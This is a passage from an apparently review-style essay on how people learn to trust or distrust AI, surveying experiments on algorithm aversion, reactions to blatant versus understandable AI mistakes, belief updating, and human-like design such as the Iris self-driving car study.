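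Accuracy has fallen from 100 to 67 percent, even though the stronger model can do everything the weaker one can. But the user also has ten more right answers than before. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the user would have been better off with the weaker model.

Vafa and his co-authors collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise, using questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they saw no connection and kept their original estimate. The connections they did make could be badly wrong. After seeing a model correctly track the positions of players in a football puzzle, some participants became more confident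 that it would solve a nearly identical puzzle, but it got that one wrong.

The researchers then trained a small language model to imitate how people revised their estimates, and compared the imitated beliefs with the actual performance of eight AI models. For a user willing to rely on a model at 50 percent confidence, the beliefs matched GPT-4's performance best. GPT-4 scored 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.466 for Alpaca, a much weaker model. For a user who needs 99 percent confidence, because one mistake does as much harm as 99 right answers do good, GPT-4 scored worst of the eight, at 0.379, and Alpaca scored best, at 0.392.

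That reversal is thin evidence that more capable models can do worse on the tasks people choose for them when mistakes are costly. The gap between the best and worst scores is only 0.013, and the participants never chose tasks for GPT-4 or any other model. The scores rely on simulated beliefs formed after one answer, while real users see many. However, Vafa and colleagues prove that a model can be at least as good as another on every question and still do worse in use, if people choose badly enough which questions to ask it.

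### When a machine fails at something easy

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) proposed in *Human Learning about AI* that people predict when AI will fail by "human projection", assuming that whatever is hard for people is also hard for AI. Human difficulty is a good guide to how other people will perform. Someone who can solve quadratic equations can almost certainly add fractions, so someone who gets fractions wrong will probably struggle with harder problems too.

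To test the rule on a machine, the researchers gave adults and ChatGPT 3.5 (the August 2023 version) 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. ChatGPT got 82 percent right and the adults 67 percent. But ChatGPT failed about as often on the problems people found easy as on those they found hard.

The 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's answers, however, thought it was less likely to solve a problem the harder that problem was for humans. Their predictions fell only about half as steeply with difficulty as those of the 222 participants who predicted a randomly chosen person's answers. People also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one. Today's models would get nearly all of these school problems right, so the scores are out of date, but the experiment measured people's expectations, which may change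 more slowly.

In a further experiment, 117 participants had to decide who should solve two sets of problems.

| | Success rate of people | Success rate of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that are easy for people | 78% | 66% |
| Problems that are hard for people | 23% | 66% |

Participants made 60 practice choices, saw the result of each, and then settled on a policy for assigning easy and hard problems to people or ChatGPT. The best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to ChatGPT, which would average 72 percent correct, compared with 66 percent for giving everything to ChatGPT. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 55 percent of participants found the best policy and 34 percent gave the AI everything. When participants saw the same AI presented as a "black box", 73 percent found the best policy and only 15 percent gave it everything.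 These figures are rough because each group had fewer than 60 people, but they suggest that people notice a machine's pattern of failures more easily when nothing encourages them to think of it as a person.

Dreyfuss and Raux also worked with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions on the website ParentData. Dewey sometimes misunderstood a question and answered a different one. They collected pairs of these answers that parents rated as equally useless, but in which one mistake was more understandable than the other. Suppose a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. Advice about where in the car to install the seat and advice about brands of baby food are both useless, but a person might have misheard the question as the first, while the second is baffling.

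About 450 current or expectant parents saw the understandable mistakes, and about as many saw the baffling ones. The baffling mistakes lowered trust by 75 percent more than the understandable ones did. Afterwards, 39 percent of the parents who had seen baffling mistakes chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 percent of those who had seen understandable ones. Far fewer used Dewey later, roughly 6 people (1.3 percent) in the baffling group and 15 (3.3 percent) in the other.

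Dreyfuss and Raux regard this as an error, because most of Dewey's answers were very useful and its strange mistakes did not mean that it was bad overall. But the parents saw only failures that the researchers had selected, so they had little way of knowing how good Dewey usually was. A parent who sees Dewey answer a question about car seats with information about baby food might also reasonably conclude that its next mistake is impossible to predict. That parent would be worried about Dewey's predictability rather than its average quality, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two worries.

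### What people will pay for a tool with odd failures

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a study of 577 American adults, found little sign that failures on easy tasks put people off enough to make them pay less for an AI tool. Participants watched a tool attempt ten diagrams, from three boxes in a row to seven boxes with a fork. The researchers planted one, three or five errors, either in the simplest diagrams or in the most complex.

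Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a prize of 50 cents for each success. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under these rules, the best strategy is to bid exactly what using the tool is worth to the bidder. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. They were 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 when they were on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.161).

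This doesn't refute Dreyfuss and Raux. The experiment was large enough to detect a difference of about five cents but would probably miss one of a cent or two. The type of error did make a significant difference to answers on a questionnaire about how useful AI is. It also affected the bids of people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, at least when they had seen five errors. Averaging the bids may also hide an effect, because people who had learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for complex ones, and the two changes could cancel out.

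Anthis and colleagues suggest that alignment and clarity affect how people react to a machine's uneven abilities. Alignment is how closely the machine's strengths and weaknesses match what people expected, and clarity is how sure people are about where it will fail. Calculators have abilities unlike any human's, since they excel at arithmetic and can do nothing else, but people know what they can do and rely on them without hesitation. A tool that fails only on the simplest diagrams is surprising, but its pattern of failure is easy to see.

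They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test. They suggest making the errors random or tying them to something inconspicuous, such as unusual characters in the labels. Every participant so far has seen something like Program A, with its tattoos, and the crucial comparison is with Program B.

The bids also changed surprisingly little. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate participants had watched, a chance to use it would be worth 45 cents after one error in ten (0.9 × 50) and 25 cents after five. The bids fell by only 6 cents, compared with this 20-cent drop in value. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, which may explain why they were cautious even after seeing it do well. They also seem to have learned less from its record than they could have.

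### Beliefs that carry over from one task to another

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured this sluggishness directly. In the study, 240 people used a simulated assistant for three tasks, in varying order, with ten rounds of each. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30 percent of the time when checking grammar, 60 percent when planning a day's travel and 90 percent when answering questions about pictures. After each round, participants saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

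The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief given new evidence. Suppose someone believes the assistant is right 70 percent of the time, as firmly as if they had seen it get 7 out of 10 answers right. If its next answer is wrong, the record becomes 7 out of 11, so the belief should fall to about 64 percent. Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far, which in this case would leave them at about 67 percent. At that pace they would eventually learn how good the assistant was at each task, but ten rounds gave them little time to do so.

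People also carried their estimates of the assistant's accuracy from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate was 10 points higher than another person's at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. People who thought the assistant was more accurate were more likely to let it answer for them.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational, since the assistant's accuracy at grammar in their experiment had nothing to do with its accuracy at travel. But participants had no way of knowing that. Outside the laboratory, a company that builds a good grammar checker may well be better than average at building a travel planner, so some carry-over makes sense, though it is harder to say how much.

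Muir and Moray found that distrust of one function of an automatic component in a milk plant spread to the component's other functions, but not to a separate component in the same plant. Trust in a chatbot may spread from one task to another in a similar way, because a chatbot looks like a single component. It checks grammar, plans holidays and discusses skin moles in the same window and the same tone, and nothing on the screen shows which tasks it does well and which it does badly.

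### Whether AI is too unpredictable to trust

Some writers go further and argue that AI is too unpredictable and opaque for anyone to trust. The American academic Mark Bailey made a version of this argument in a 2023 essay.

1. To trust something, a person must be able to predict what it will do.
2. To predict what it will do, the person must understand how it reaches its decisions.
3. Nobody understands how AI systems reach their decisions.
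4. So nobody can predict what AI will do, and nobody can trust it.

Taken literally, the conclusion is false, since surveys find that many people do trust AI. It makes more sense as a claim that people shouldn't trust it. Jones (2026), in *The psychology behind our anxiety toward black box algorithms*, makes the related claim that people are wary of AI because it is opaque: "We don't understand it, so we don't trust it." Opacity can be only part of the explanation, because Paul Meehl's clinicians resisted statistical formulas in the 1950s even though the formulas were simple and the clinicians understood them.

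Prediction doesn't require understanding, and the assumption that it does is the weakest step in the argument. Few people could explain how a calculator works, and doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. A long record of results was enough to predict what each would do. Similarly, the trainee doctor needs to know only that Program A fails on tattoos, not why. A false sense of understanding can even make predictions worse, as it seems to have done for participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's study who saw the AI presented as a chatbot with a name.

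Understanding a program becomes important when its record doesn't cover the case at hand. If a patient has henna on the skin, the trainee can't predict from past results whether Program A will fail, but could if they knew that it mistakes ink for pigment. A record can also go out of date when the supplier updates the program or the clinic buys a new camera. People use chatbots for so many different things that they often have no relevant record to rely on.

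Whether anyone understands how an AI reaches its decisions also depends on the type of system. It is close to true that nobody understands this for large language models, because their output results from billions of calculations that no one can follow in full. But people do understand how a scoring formula with six inputs reaches its result, and many hospitals and banks would also call that AI.

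The remaining premise is that trust requires prediction. Trust always involves some uncertainty, so the premise depends on what a person needs to predict. People can predict that about ten in a hundred of Program B's answers will be wrong, though not which ones. The trainee working alone would get twenty wrong. Program B is therefore the better choice unless its average mistake does more than twice as much harm as the trainee's.

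A machine that fails in unfamiliar ways may make mistakes that no doctor would, such as calling an obvious melanoma a bruise. Good average performance is also little reassurance when a single failure would be disastrous and irreversible. Unpredictability is therefore a good reason not to rely on certain systems for decisions where nobody can foresee the failures, catch them in time or accept the consequences, but it isn't a reason to distrust AI with every decision.

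A common reply is that people are opaque too. Patients can't inspect a surgeon's brain, and surgeons can't fully explain their own judgement, but patients trust them because of their training and record. People seem to treat human and automatic partners broadly alike. In Stephan Lewandowsky's pasteurisation experiments, published as *The dynamics of trust*, trust fell quickly when performance declined, whether participants believed their partner was a person or a machine.

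The reply is right that opacity alone doesn't rule out trust. But people can predict other people more easily than they can predict machines, because people find roughly the same things hard. Human projection is a mistake only when the other party isn't human. Unpredictable behaviour may make a machine seem more like a person, but it doesn't make the machine easier to predict. Jones adds that when people make flawed decisions, "at least we can ask them 'why?'" Chatbots will answer that question too, and both people and chatbots can give a plausible answer that isn't the real reason. But a surgeon can lose a licence over a bad answer, which gives the patient some reason to expect the surgeon to take care.

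Human and machine mistakes also spread differently. Doctors have different weaknesses, so a patient misdiagnosed by one can try another. If a thousand hospitals install Program A, all of them will misdiagnose tattooed patients, and a second opinion from another of these hospitals will repeat the error. But once one hospital discovers the problem, it can warn the others.

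## Whether mistakes cost machines more trust than people

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) argued in *Algorithm Aversion* that people forgive machines less readily than they forgive other people. People often learn where a machine fails by watching it fail, and how readily they forgive it may affect what they do next. In the paper's example, a driver leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and arrives twenty minutes late. Most drivers would shrug off the delay if the detour had been their own idea, but many would hesitate to follow a navigation app again if it had suggested the detour.

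Researchers now use "algorithm aversion" for several situations. According to *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024), people may prefer a human when the algorithm is better, when the human is better, or when nobody knows which is better. Only people who turn down a better algorithm are clearly making a mistake. Sunstein and Gaffe sort the causes into internal factors (such as a wish to stay in control), general discomfort with technology, and doubts about whether an algorithm suits a particular task. They also list "asymmetrical forgiveness", a stronger negative reaction to an algorithm's error than to a human's.

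### Betting on a forecast

Dietvorst and his co-authors ran five experiments in which people bet on forecasts made by a human or a statistical model. In the first, 361 participants played admissions officers at a business school. They read the applications of real former students, including test scores and work experience, and predicted each student's percentile rank among classmates. The researchers had built a model that made the same predictions from the same information.

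They then divided participants at random into four groups, which differed in what they saw before placing their bets. Later, participants rated their confidence in the model and in themselves from 1 to 5.

| Group | What participants saw first | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Human | Their own 15 forecasts and the true results | 3.17 | 2.47 |
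| Model | The model's 15 forecasts and the true results | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Model and human | Both sets of forecasts and the true results | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus. This single choice covered ten new students, and each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth earned $1.

People tended to bet on the model unless they had seen its forecasts, in which case they tended to bet on themselves. The paper's significance tests imply that the share choosing the model was roughly 40 percentage points lower in the group that saw both the model's forecasts and their own than in the two groups that never saw the model's. The gap was smaller in the other experiments that made this comparison. In two of them, people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, and in one they chose between the model and a stranger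 from the first experiment.

| Task | Human alternative | Participants | Model's average error | Human's average error | Approximate fall in share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Oneself | 361 | 23.1 percentiles | 26.7 percentiles | 40 points |
| Air passengers | Oneself | 410 | 4.3 ranks | 8.5 ranks | 13 points |
| Air passengers (repeat) | Oneself | 1,036 | 4.4 ranks | 8.3 ranks | 16 points |
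| Students | A stranger | 354 | 23.1 percentiles | 26.7 percentiles | 24 points |

In the remaining experiment, all 206 participants saw both sets of forecasts, but the payment rule varied. People were least likely to choose the model when a forecast within 20 percentiles earned the dollar. The easier target made them more confident in themselves but no less confident in the model.

In the first experiment, the model's forecasts would have earned participants an average bonus of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts, so people who bet on themselves gave up more than a fifth of the bonus. In the larger airline experiment, they gave up about two-fifths. Across the five experiments, 83 percent of the people who were shown both sets of forecasts saw the model beat the human.

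Seeing the model's forecasts made people's trust in it better calibrated, even though it led them to make worse choices, and they still overestimated its accuracy. In the first experiment, the control group expected the model to be within 5 percentiles of the correct answer 47 percent of the time, while people who had seen only the model's forecasts expected 28 percent. The true figure was about 18 percent.

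People who saw both sets of forecasts tended to bet on their own, even though they expected the model to be more accurate. They thought the model would be within 5 percentiles of the correct answer 37 percent of the time, and that they would be 32 percent of the time. Across the experiments, most people who were equally confident in both chose the human. An article from Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst now works, reports his explanation that people treat human judgement as the default and ask whether an algorithm meets some target, when they should ask whether it is better than the human.

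### How far one mistake should move belief

Suppose a program that diagnoses skin conditions has been right in 90 of 100 cases and then gets the next one wrong. If its record is the only evidence, Bayes' rule lowers the estimate of its accuracy from 90/100 to 90/101, or about 89 percent. Only a much shorter record would justify a bigger change. It would take 13 mistakes in a row to bring the estimate below 80 percent, the accuracy of the trainee doctor in the earlier example. Someone who knew for certain that the program was right 90 percent of the time should not change their estimate, because they already expected one mistake in ten.

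Now suppose a patient thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the program never makes mistakes and a 20 percent chance that it is broken and right only half the time. This patient also expects it to be right 90 percent of the time (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50). But a single mistake proves that the program isn't perfect, so the patient concludes that it is broken, and the estimate drops to 50 percent. The patient has followed Bayes' rule correctly, and the estimate drops this far because of the mistaken starting belief that a machine is either perfect or broken.

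Participants in Biswas and colleagues' experiment revised their estimates too little after a machine's mistakes, which shows that people don't always overreact to them. Any explanation of algorithm aversion therefore has to identify what people believed before the mistake or how they use their beliefs afterwards.

### Expecting a perfect machine

Mary Dzindolet's research for the American army supports the idea that people expect too much of machines. Students saw about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three-quarters of a second, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present. In one set of experiments, they learned a computer's answer only after giving their own. They then chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the computer's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials. Even among students told that the computer had done far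 better than they had, 81 percent chose their own answers (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001, *A Framework of Automation Use*).

When students in a similar experiment saw the computer's answer first, they relied on it too much. They made mistakes in 27 percent of the cases where the computer was wrong and 13 percent of those where it was right. People may therefore refuse to hand a task to a machine but still let its suggestions mislead them.

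Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, found that students at first considered the computer trustworthy, but came to distrust even a reliable one after seeing it make mistakes. This did not happen when the researchers explained why the computer might err. An explanation lets people think of a machine as good but with a known weakness, rather than as either perfect or broken. But the explanation also increased trust in computers that were not trustworthy.

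Dietvorst and colleagues measured expectations more directly. In their larger airline experiment, participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. They expected to get 17 right themselves and got about 2. After seeing how the model performed, people expected it to get 15 exactly right, and after seeing how they performed themselves, they expected to get 8.

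People's expectations of themselves and of the model both fell by half, so by this measure they learned as much from their own mistakes as from the model's. But only their confidence in the model fell significantly. High expectations explain why trust in a machine can fall further, but not why people excuse their own mistakes after a similar disappointment.

### The belief that machines cannot learn

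People may forgive a human mistake because they expect the person to learn from it. In *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) told 200 people that either a psychologist or an algorithm had judged personality traits correctly 80 percent of the time. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the psychologist's ability to learn from mistakes at 5.77 and the algorithm's at 4.48. They also trusted the psychologist slightly more (4.99 compared with 4.62).

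In another experiment, some participants read that an algorithm's or a psychologist's accuracy had risen from 60 to 70 to 80 percent over a year, while others saw only the final figure. Evidence of improvement raised trust in the algorithm from 4.48 to 5.00 but left trust in the psychologist almost unchanged, at 4.96 and 4.97. People seem to have assumed the psychologist would improve anyway.

The researchers then had 300 people choose either a psychologist or an algorithm to evaluate someone's personality. Those who chose the accurate one entered a lottery for a $1 bonus. Participants learned nothing about the psychologist's record.

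| What participants knew about the algorithm | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.7% |
| Right 80% of the time | 50.5% |
| Improved from 60% to 80% over a year | 66.3% |

Evidence of improvement increased the share by about 16 points, but the plain record had already increased it by 24, even though it showed that the algorithm was wrong one time in five. Seeing an error rate can increase people's trust if they expected a worse one. Participants probably had low expectations of an algorithm that judges personality, while Dietvorst's participants had expected the model to perform much better than it did.

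Reich's participants read summaries and never watched the algorithm fail, which limits what the experiments show about reactions to mistakes. The algorithm's improving record also gave them a practical reason to choose it, since someone who extended the trend would expect its next evaluations to be right more than 80 percent of the time.

Changing the label had a similar effect. When people could judge the quality of an artwork themselves or leave it to "an algorithm", 43.6 percent left it to the algorithm. When it was called "a machine learning algorithm", 66.7 percent did, although nobody had shown them that it learned anything. By Jacovi and colleagues' definition, any extra trust that comes from the word "learning" alone is unwarranted.

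Dietvorst's participants also rated humans better than the model at learning from mistakes. The model was a fixed formula, so it could not learn. But that difference should not have affected their bets, because participants got no feedback during the ten forecasts that counted and had no opportunity to learn either.

### Taking a chance on a perfect answer

People might also choose a human because a human could get the answer exactly right. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) tested this in nine studies with 4,820 participants. Dietvorst and Bharti proposed that each extra unit of error bothers people less than the one before, so the difference between being exactly right and being off by two feels much larger than the difference between being off by 10 and being off by 12.

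Suppose an algorithm's forecasts are always off by 4, while a person's are exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half. The person's average error is 5, so the algorithm is more accurate on average. But if dissatisfaction grows with the square root of the error, it is 2 with the algorithm (the square root of 4) and averages about 1.6 with the person (half the square root of 10). Someone with these preferences would choose the person.

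In some of the studies, participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. When the outcome became harder to predict, the algorithm, like any forecaster, was less likely to be exactly right, and people became more likely to rely on themselves. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* reports that they did so even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average. Dietvorst told the magazine that humans "could knock it out of the park" or make a really bad forecast.

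In *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, Dietvorst (2025) found the same preference for being exactly right in 16 further studies. For example, a random number generator might produce whole numbers from 0 to 5, with 5 the most common and an average of 3.2. A statistician who wants to minimise squared error would predict 3.2, even though the generator can never produce it, but people tend to predict the most likely outcome, here 5. This makes sense when only an exact answer has value, as in a guessing game, but less sense for a hospital estimating how many beds it will need, because a large shortage does more harm than a small one.

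This preference can explain why people avoid algorithms in investing and other areas where nobody can be exactly right very often, but it doesn't explain the reaction to mistakes in the 2015 experiments well. Participants in every group favoured the model over the human when asked which was more likely to make a perfect prediction, so a preference for perfect answers should have led them to choose the model. Even among participants in the larger airline experiment who thought the model was more likely to be perfect, 55 percent of those who had seen it perform chose it, compared with 63 percent of those who had not.

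### Being new to the job

In most experiments, the human is the usual choice and the machine is the new option. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, suspected that people judge a new option harshly whether or not it is a machine. They gave each of 1,199 people one of two fictional scenarios. In one, a college tested its screening on 100 past applications, and the screener missed 16 of the 30 from students who had failed to graduate. In the other, a quality check missed 12 of 30 faulty loudspeakers.

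The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm had made the mistakes. They also varied which of the two was the usual method, describing it as ten years old, used by 85 percent of the industry and essential to the system. Participants then recommended a human or an algorithm for the future. The table shows the share who recommended whichever had made the mistakes.

| Scenario | Status of whoever made the mistakes | Human erred | Algorithm erred |
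|---|---|---|---|
| College admissions | Usual method | 55% | 19% |
| College admissions | Newcomer | 18% | 11% |
| Loudspeakers | Usual method | 48% | 31% |
| Loudspeakers | Newcomer | 7% | 6% |

Tariq and colleagues compare the human and the algorithm within the same company. When the algorithm was the usual method and a mistake had occurred, people recommended the human and the algorithm about equally often in the admissions case (18 percent for the human, 19 percent for the algorithm) and favoured the algorithm in the loudspeaker case (7 percent for the human, 31 percent for the algorithm). They conclude that presenting the algorithm as the usual method completely offset algorithm aversion in these recommendations.

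However, this comparison is between an established algorithm and a human newcomer. When the human and the algorithm had the same status, as in each row of the table, people still recommended the algorithm less, although the gap was tiny for newcomers in the loudspeaker case. In admissions, being a machine lowered recommendations by about 21 points on average, nearly as much as being new (23 points). In the loudspeaker case, being a machine lowered them by 9 points and being new by 33. People also rated an algorithm's mistakes as slightly more serious and worrying than a human's when the algorithm was the usual method.

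Favouring the established method can be reasonable, because ten years of use by most of an industry is some evidence that a method works, and replacing something essential is expensive. It is also unclear how much of the remaining gap is a reaction to mistakes, because every version of the story included one. Participants may have preferred human admissions officers from the start. On this evidence, novelty explains much of the apparent intolerance of machines, and we expect it to weaken as AI becomes the usual choice.

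### Mistakes that anyone can spot

The explanations so far concern who makes a mistake, but Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman (2026) looked at the mistake itself in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*. They call a mistake blatant if even people with little expertise confidently recognise it as one. A program makes a blatant mistake if it calls a tattoo a melanoma, but not if it confuses two similar rashes, even if both mistakes lead to the wrong treatment.

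In the first of four experiments, participants avoided an algorithm that made obvious mistakes, though less so when the researchers had increased the participants' expertise. In the second, obvious mistakes put people off a model for estimating quantities more than mistakes that were equally wrong but harder to spot. A later experiment found the same for a large language model on a reasoning task. The remaining experiment directly replicated an influential study of algorithm aversion and suggested that obvious mistakes had contributed to the original result.

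In both the estimation and the reasoning task, some participants saw another person make the blatant mistake, and they avoided that person much as others avoided the algorithm. This is the most serious challenge to the claim that people are especially unforgiving of machines. If people react similarly to a stranger and to a language model, they are mainly reacting to visible incompetence.

Avoiding an adviser after a blatant mistake can be reasonable. Someone who spots a mistake has found a case where their own judgement was better, and this matters most when they must accept or reject all of the adviser's forecasts, as Dietvorst's participants had to. If they can check each answer, subtle mistakes are more dangerous, because they would catch the blatant ones. Someone who stops using a program because it called a tattoo a melanoma may switch to one whose mistakes they can't see.

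Earlier work is harder to reconcile with this account. *To err is human, not algorithmic* (Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, 2021) found that people reacted more harshly to algorithms that made mistakes than to humans who did. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarises this result as people losing trust faster in algorithms, regardless of how severe the error was. But severity is different from blatancy, since even a disastrous mistake can be hard to spot.

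Obvious mistakes probably can't explain all of the 2015 results either. In the experiment where everyone saw both sets of forecasts, participants rated the model as better than themselves at avoiding obvious mistakes, but many still preferred their own forecasts.

Dietvorst's experiments also suggest that people may be excusing themselves rather than humans in general. When participants were the human forecasters, seeing their own mistakes lowered their confidence in themselves by 0.23 points on the five-point scale, a drop that could be due to chance. Seeing a stranger's mistakes lowered confidence in the stranger by 0.32 points, which was statistically significant. In the same two experiments, the model's mistakes lowered confidence in the model by 0.55 and 0.44 points. The gap between human and machine therefore shrank from 0.32 to 0.12 points when people were judging someone else.

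The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of the claim that machines lose more trust than people do when they make mistakes. People often stick with their own judgement after seeing a machine that outperforms them err. In written scenarios, they judge a machine's mistakes somewhat more harshly than a person's, even when the machine is the established method. But there is little evidence that they will generally forgive another person for a glaring mistake and abandon a machine for the same one. They may be more tolerant of a machine they can influence, since *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) found that people accepted errors more readily when they could adjust the algorithm's forecasts.

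People could react differently to mistakes made in conversation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) notes that earlier experiments mostly restricted advice to fixed formats, such as yes-or-no cues or short written explanations. A long exchange gives people more evidence of an assistant's competence, but it also gives the assistant more ways to persuade them. A fluent explanation could make a mistake less obvious.

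### When one AI's mistake counts against others

Humans and machines differ more clearly in how far distrust spreads after a mistake. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four experiments in different settings that compared an AI's error with a similar human error. People generalised more from the AI's error to other AI systems than from the person's error to other people. This seemed to be because they believed AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes, a belief similar to the one Reich and colleagues found.

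In the simulated milk plant, by contrast, distrust of one automatic component did not spread to a separate one. Operators could see that the components were different machines doing different jobs. People who use AI products often know little about how each one works, and they may treat the products as a single thing partly because all of them are called "AI".

People are sometimes right to trust other AI systems less after one makes a mistake, because programs built on the same underlying model can have the same weakness. But a chatbot's bad advice about a rash is little evidence of how well a scoring formula for heart disease works, even if clinics advertise both as AI.

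Developers have difficulty preventing this kind of misplaced distrust. A company can test its own program, explain where it fails and correct its mistakes, and still lose users because of another company's product. Patients may give up on all AIs after they stop trusting one, though they usually look for another doctor when they lose trust in their own.

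## Human-like qualities and trust

Patients who lose trust in one doctor may still trust others because they see each doctor as an individual. Companies try to give machines some of that individuality by adding a name, face, voice or friendly manner, hoping that people will trust something that resembles a person. Early experiments suggested that these features increase trust, but larger, more recent ones have found that they can make a machine seem somewhat more human without changing how much people trust it.

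### Looks, speech and the appearance of a mind

A machine can look human, talk like a human or seem to have a mind, and these qualities don't always occur together. A shop mannequin looks human, but people don't think it has a mind. A chatbot can talk like a person without having a face. A robot vacuum cleaner doesn't look or talk like a person, but its owner may still talk as if it has intentions.

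People may infer from a machine's looks and speech that it has a mind. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (2026) uses "human-likeness" for such cues and "anthropomorphism" for what people infer from them. Anthropomorphising a machine means attributing human traits, intentions or feelings to it.

Designers can add human-like cues to a machine, such as a photograph of a smiling woman, but they can't control how human it seems to people. If adding the photograph has no effect on trust, either seeming human doesn't affect trust or the photograph failed to make the machine seem human. To tell which, an experiment has to measure both how human the machine seems and how much people trust it.

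### Why people see humans in machines

*On Seeing Human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) attributes anthropomorphism to what people know about humans, their wish to understand and control things, and their wish for company.

When people can't see how something works inside, they reason from what they know from being human and living among other humans. Chicago Booth's *Are You Looking at Me* explains that features such as eyes or a voice bring this knowledge to mind.

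Psychologists call the wish to understand, predict and control one's surroundings "effectance motivation", a term that Waytz's chapter *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* traces to 1959. People can easily explain a machine's unpredictable behavior by attributing human intentions to it. An office worker who says that the printer hates deadlines is wrong about why it jams, but can still use that explanation to predict when it will jam.

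People who lack company are also more likely to see human qualities in things. The same chatbot may therefore seem more human to a lonely user than to one with a busy social life.

The theory doesn't imply that people will trust the human qualities they see in AI, since people know that humans can be careless or dishonest as well as skilful.

### A car called Iris

The best-known evidence that human-likeness raises trust comes from a driving simulator study, *The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014). It divided 100 people into three groups. The first drove an ordinary car, the second had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and the third had the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a recorded human voice. Iris spoke nearly the same script that an experimenter read to the second group, so both groups had the same information.

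Participants rated the car after about six minutes. On a second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit them in a crash that the researchers had made almost impossible to avoid. The researchers treated staying calm as a sign of trust, and measured calmness by combining the change in people's heart rate with how startled they looked on video.

| Measure | Ordinary car | Self-driving car | Iris |
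|---|---|---|---|
| How far the car seemed to have a mind (0 to 10) | 2.63 | 5.86 | 7.30 |
| Trust on a questionnaire (standardised) | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Calmness in the crash (standardised) | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 |
| Blame for the car and its makers (standardised) | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.11 |

People felt that a self-driving car named Iris seemed to have more of a mind than a nameless one. They also stayed calmer with Iris and blamed the car and its makers less, but they did not report trusting it significantly more (p = 0.14). The paper's main result, a rise in overall trust of about half a standard deviation (d = 0.48), comes from averaging eight questionnaire items with heart rate and startle. Those two bodily measures account for nearly half of the rise.

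Calmness is an indirect sign of trust. A pleasant voice might relax people whatever they think of the driving, and someone who fully trusted the car to avoid accidents might have been more shocked by one. General Motors, which had an interest in learning how to make people comfortable with self-driving cars, partly funded the research.

### Advice that gets worse

In *Almost Human*, De Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) reported three experiments in which people received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more human-like advisers fell less, especially under greater uncertainty. When the advisers tried to repair trust in a human-like way, these differences largely disappeared.

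De Visser and colleagues called this "trust resilience". These advisers were getting worse, so people who kept trusting them became less well calibrated, unless they had trusted them too little to begin with. Resilience would be desirable if a good adviser had made a single mistake.

The effect may also be fragile. In *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024) repeated the experiment with 60 people, who guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. A human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer offered them answers that went from always right to always wrong. Trust declined differently for the four advisers, but they found little evidence that trust in any of the four was resilient.

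Averaged over many experiments, human-like design seems to raise trust, though estimates of how much vary. *Talking body* cites a meta-analysis of 78 studies of robots that found a medium-sized effect, and another of 108 samples that found a positive effect for robots, chatbots and other AI serving customers. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) cites an older meta-analysis in which having a human-like face explained only about 2 percent of the variation in trust. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (2026), a systematic review, includes several recent experiments on human-like design that found no effect on trust or an effect only under certain conditions.

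### One chatbot in ten countries

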